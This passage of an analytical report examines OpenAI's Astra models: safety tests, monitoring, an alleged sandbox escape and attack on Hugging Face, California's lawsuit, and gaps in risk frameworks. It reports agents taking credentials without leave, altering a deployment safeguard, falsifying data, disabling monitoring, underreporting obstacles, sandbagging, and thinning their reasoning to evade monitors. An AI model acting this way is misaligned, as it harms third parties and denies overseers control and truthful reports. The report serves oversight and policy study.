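OpenAI ran these tests without its usual outer safeguards, so they measure the model's own behaviour. The improvement is large and appears in several situations, so it is more convincing than a single good score. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its safety document that a result of zero does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

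OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitor look for serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags, about one in 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a safeguard that had blocked it from deploying unreviewed code. Astra was flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, even though it received fewer flags overall. None of these examples was an attack on an outside party, but the July agents also relied on credentials that nobody had given them.

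Two outside groups tested Astra's conduct before the release. OpenAI reports that in AISI's simulated internet, Astra showed the attack behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. This is a different count from the 29.2% of completed attacks discussed earlier.

The safety group Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning included suspicions that it was being tested in 41 to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to think. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour did "not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment in either direction. The same doubt applies to AISI's result.

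### A model that is harder to monitor

Since the tests can't establish how Astra behaves in ordinary use, OpenAI also monitors it there. A system reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end the session if it detects a serious problem. It doesn't approve each step, so the agent may do harm before the system intervenes. For some requests from outside software, the system can send an alert but can't stop the agent.

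OpenAI found that Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra's written reasoning is often shorter and contains less evidence of what it is doing, and Astra can control that reasoning better. When researchers gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied 60.9% of the time in passages of about a thousand tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

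In another experiment, researchers told Astra to attack the service with the second flag. Some copies also learned that a monitor would read only their reasoning. Those copies wrote much less reasoning, although nobody had told them to hide anything, and some of the successful attacks had no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the agent's actions caught every attack, so developers should give monitors access to both reasoning and actions.

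A model's actions are weaker evidence when it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to answer questions on dangerous subjects wrongly and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI says it would probably be unable to catch a model that did this covertly. No test has shown Astra sandbagging its cyber evaluations, and its high scores give little reason to suspect it. Sandbagging would be harder to rule out in a later model that scored just below a threshold.

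OpenAI released Astra anyway because it considers the model better aligned, and it calls alignment the main protection against this kind of harm. This argument is weaker than it looks because some of the evidence for better alignment comes from reading the model's reasoning. The monitor in the replayed coding tasks used that reasoning to judge misbehaviour, so flags may have fallen from 73 to 34 partly because Astra wrote less of it down. The test with the second flag doesn't have this problem, since researchers could see whether the agent attacked the service.

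Monitoring also depends on how quickly people respond to an alert. California later alleged in a complaint against OpenAI that, on 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint claims that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours until people intervened. The model was an unnamed internal one, and no court has tested the claim. If it is accurate, OpenAI had got better at detecting such behaviour since July, but was still slow to stop it.

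### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI thus withheld this model because of its conduct, after releasing an earlier one with Critical cyber capability.

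GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. In the meantime, OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable models and resumed after cutting off their internet access. Training without internet access is safer for outsiders, but it doesn't show that the finished model behaves better. The safeguards for the release again applied to users. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI added filters on some cyber requests and said it was working to expand Daybreak.

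In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. OpenAI found that the model had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted its refusals in response.

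These findings compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, the last version OpenAI had released, so they don't show how far it improved on GPT-6.1, which OpenAI rejected. GPT-6.2 is worse than GPT-6 on one measure of how it reports its work, which is what OpenAI had faulted in GPT-6.1. It may still be much better than GPT-6.1 was. thezvi, however, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since models are taking on harder work and recognise tests more often.

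No outside organisation appears to have confirmed that GPT-6.2 stays within its scope better than GPT-6.1 did. Outsiders would need access to GPT-6.1, the rejected model, to make that comparison. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 on Zero Energy measured how well it could attack when told to.

### What falls between two kinds of risk

The two Critical conditions describe a model's skill and don't limit how often it may act outside its scope. OpenAI considers how often this happens when it decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and that decision stopped the release of GPT-6.1. But OpenAI hasn't published a limit, so outsiders can't tell how close GPT-6.2 came to being held back too.

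The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats cyber attacks as misuse, with a threshold for models that give people substantial help with high-impact attacks. A separate part on misalignment covers models that are good enough at reasoning and concealment to undermine human control. An agent that breaks into a stranger's system to get a better test score has the skill described by the misuse threshold, but the safeguards tied to that threshold are mainly aimed at malicious users. The agent might not meet the misalignment criteria either, because it can attack an outsider without undermining its developer's control.

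The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, similarly lists cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks. Cyber offence mostly concerns models that make large or sophisticated attacks easier, for instance by reducing the skill an attacker needs. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

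The Hugging Face attack fits neither heading well. The agents weren't helping a malicious person, and OpenAI could have shut them down at any time if it had known what they were doing, although it had arguably failed to direct them reliably. The code asks developers to consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, so a conscientious developer could assess unrequested attacks under either heading, but a less conscientious one could leave them out of each on the grounds that they belong under the other. OpenAI's approach to Astra handles this better because it treats misuse and the model's own actions as two paths to the same cyber harm.

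### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, the day before OpenAI released GPT-6.2, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

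Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but made only 27 of these cases public. Not all of these cases were successful attacks, and some may have been minor. The complaint also says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

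OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI support its point that others have the same problem. But OpenAI's reply didn't address the allegation that it missed signs of its agents escaping before the attack, and its own August report describes several such signs.

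California is seeking $2,500 from each of two named defendants for every violation it proves. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The court orders it seeks may matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says they would force OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments.

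A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers.

### Why hacking law fits badly

California's claims concern how OpenAI ran its business, so the state may not have to show that anyone at the company intended to break into Hugging Face. Prosecuting OpenAI under US federal hacking law would be harder, because the Morris ruling requires intent to access a computer without authorisation, and the OpenAI staff who started the July test intended their agents to attack programs inside a sandbox.

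The agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits, but that doesn't show what OpenAI intended. A prosecutor could point instead to the warnings OpenAI had received since May, which might show that the company was careless or even reckless. The warnings don't easily show that it intended the access, and the sections of the federal statute that punish reckless damage to a computer still require intentional access.

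The law firm Lewis Silkin distinguishes incidents in which people use AI to attack from those that an AI agent itself causes. Hacking law works reasonably well for the first kind, because somebody intended the break-in. When an agent causes the incident, the victim's best chance is probably a civil negligence claim. Such a claim is stronger against a company that ran tens of thousands of agents and had seen some of them escape than against Andrew, who ran one agent, asked it a question about a gym class, and had no such warning.
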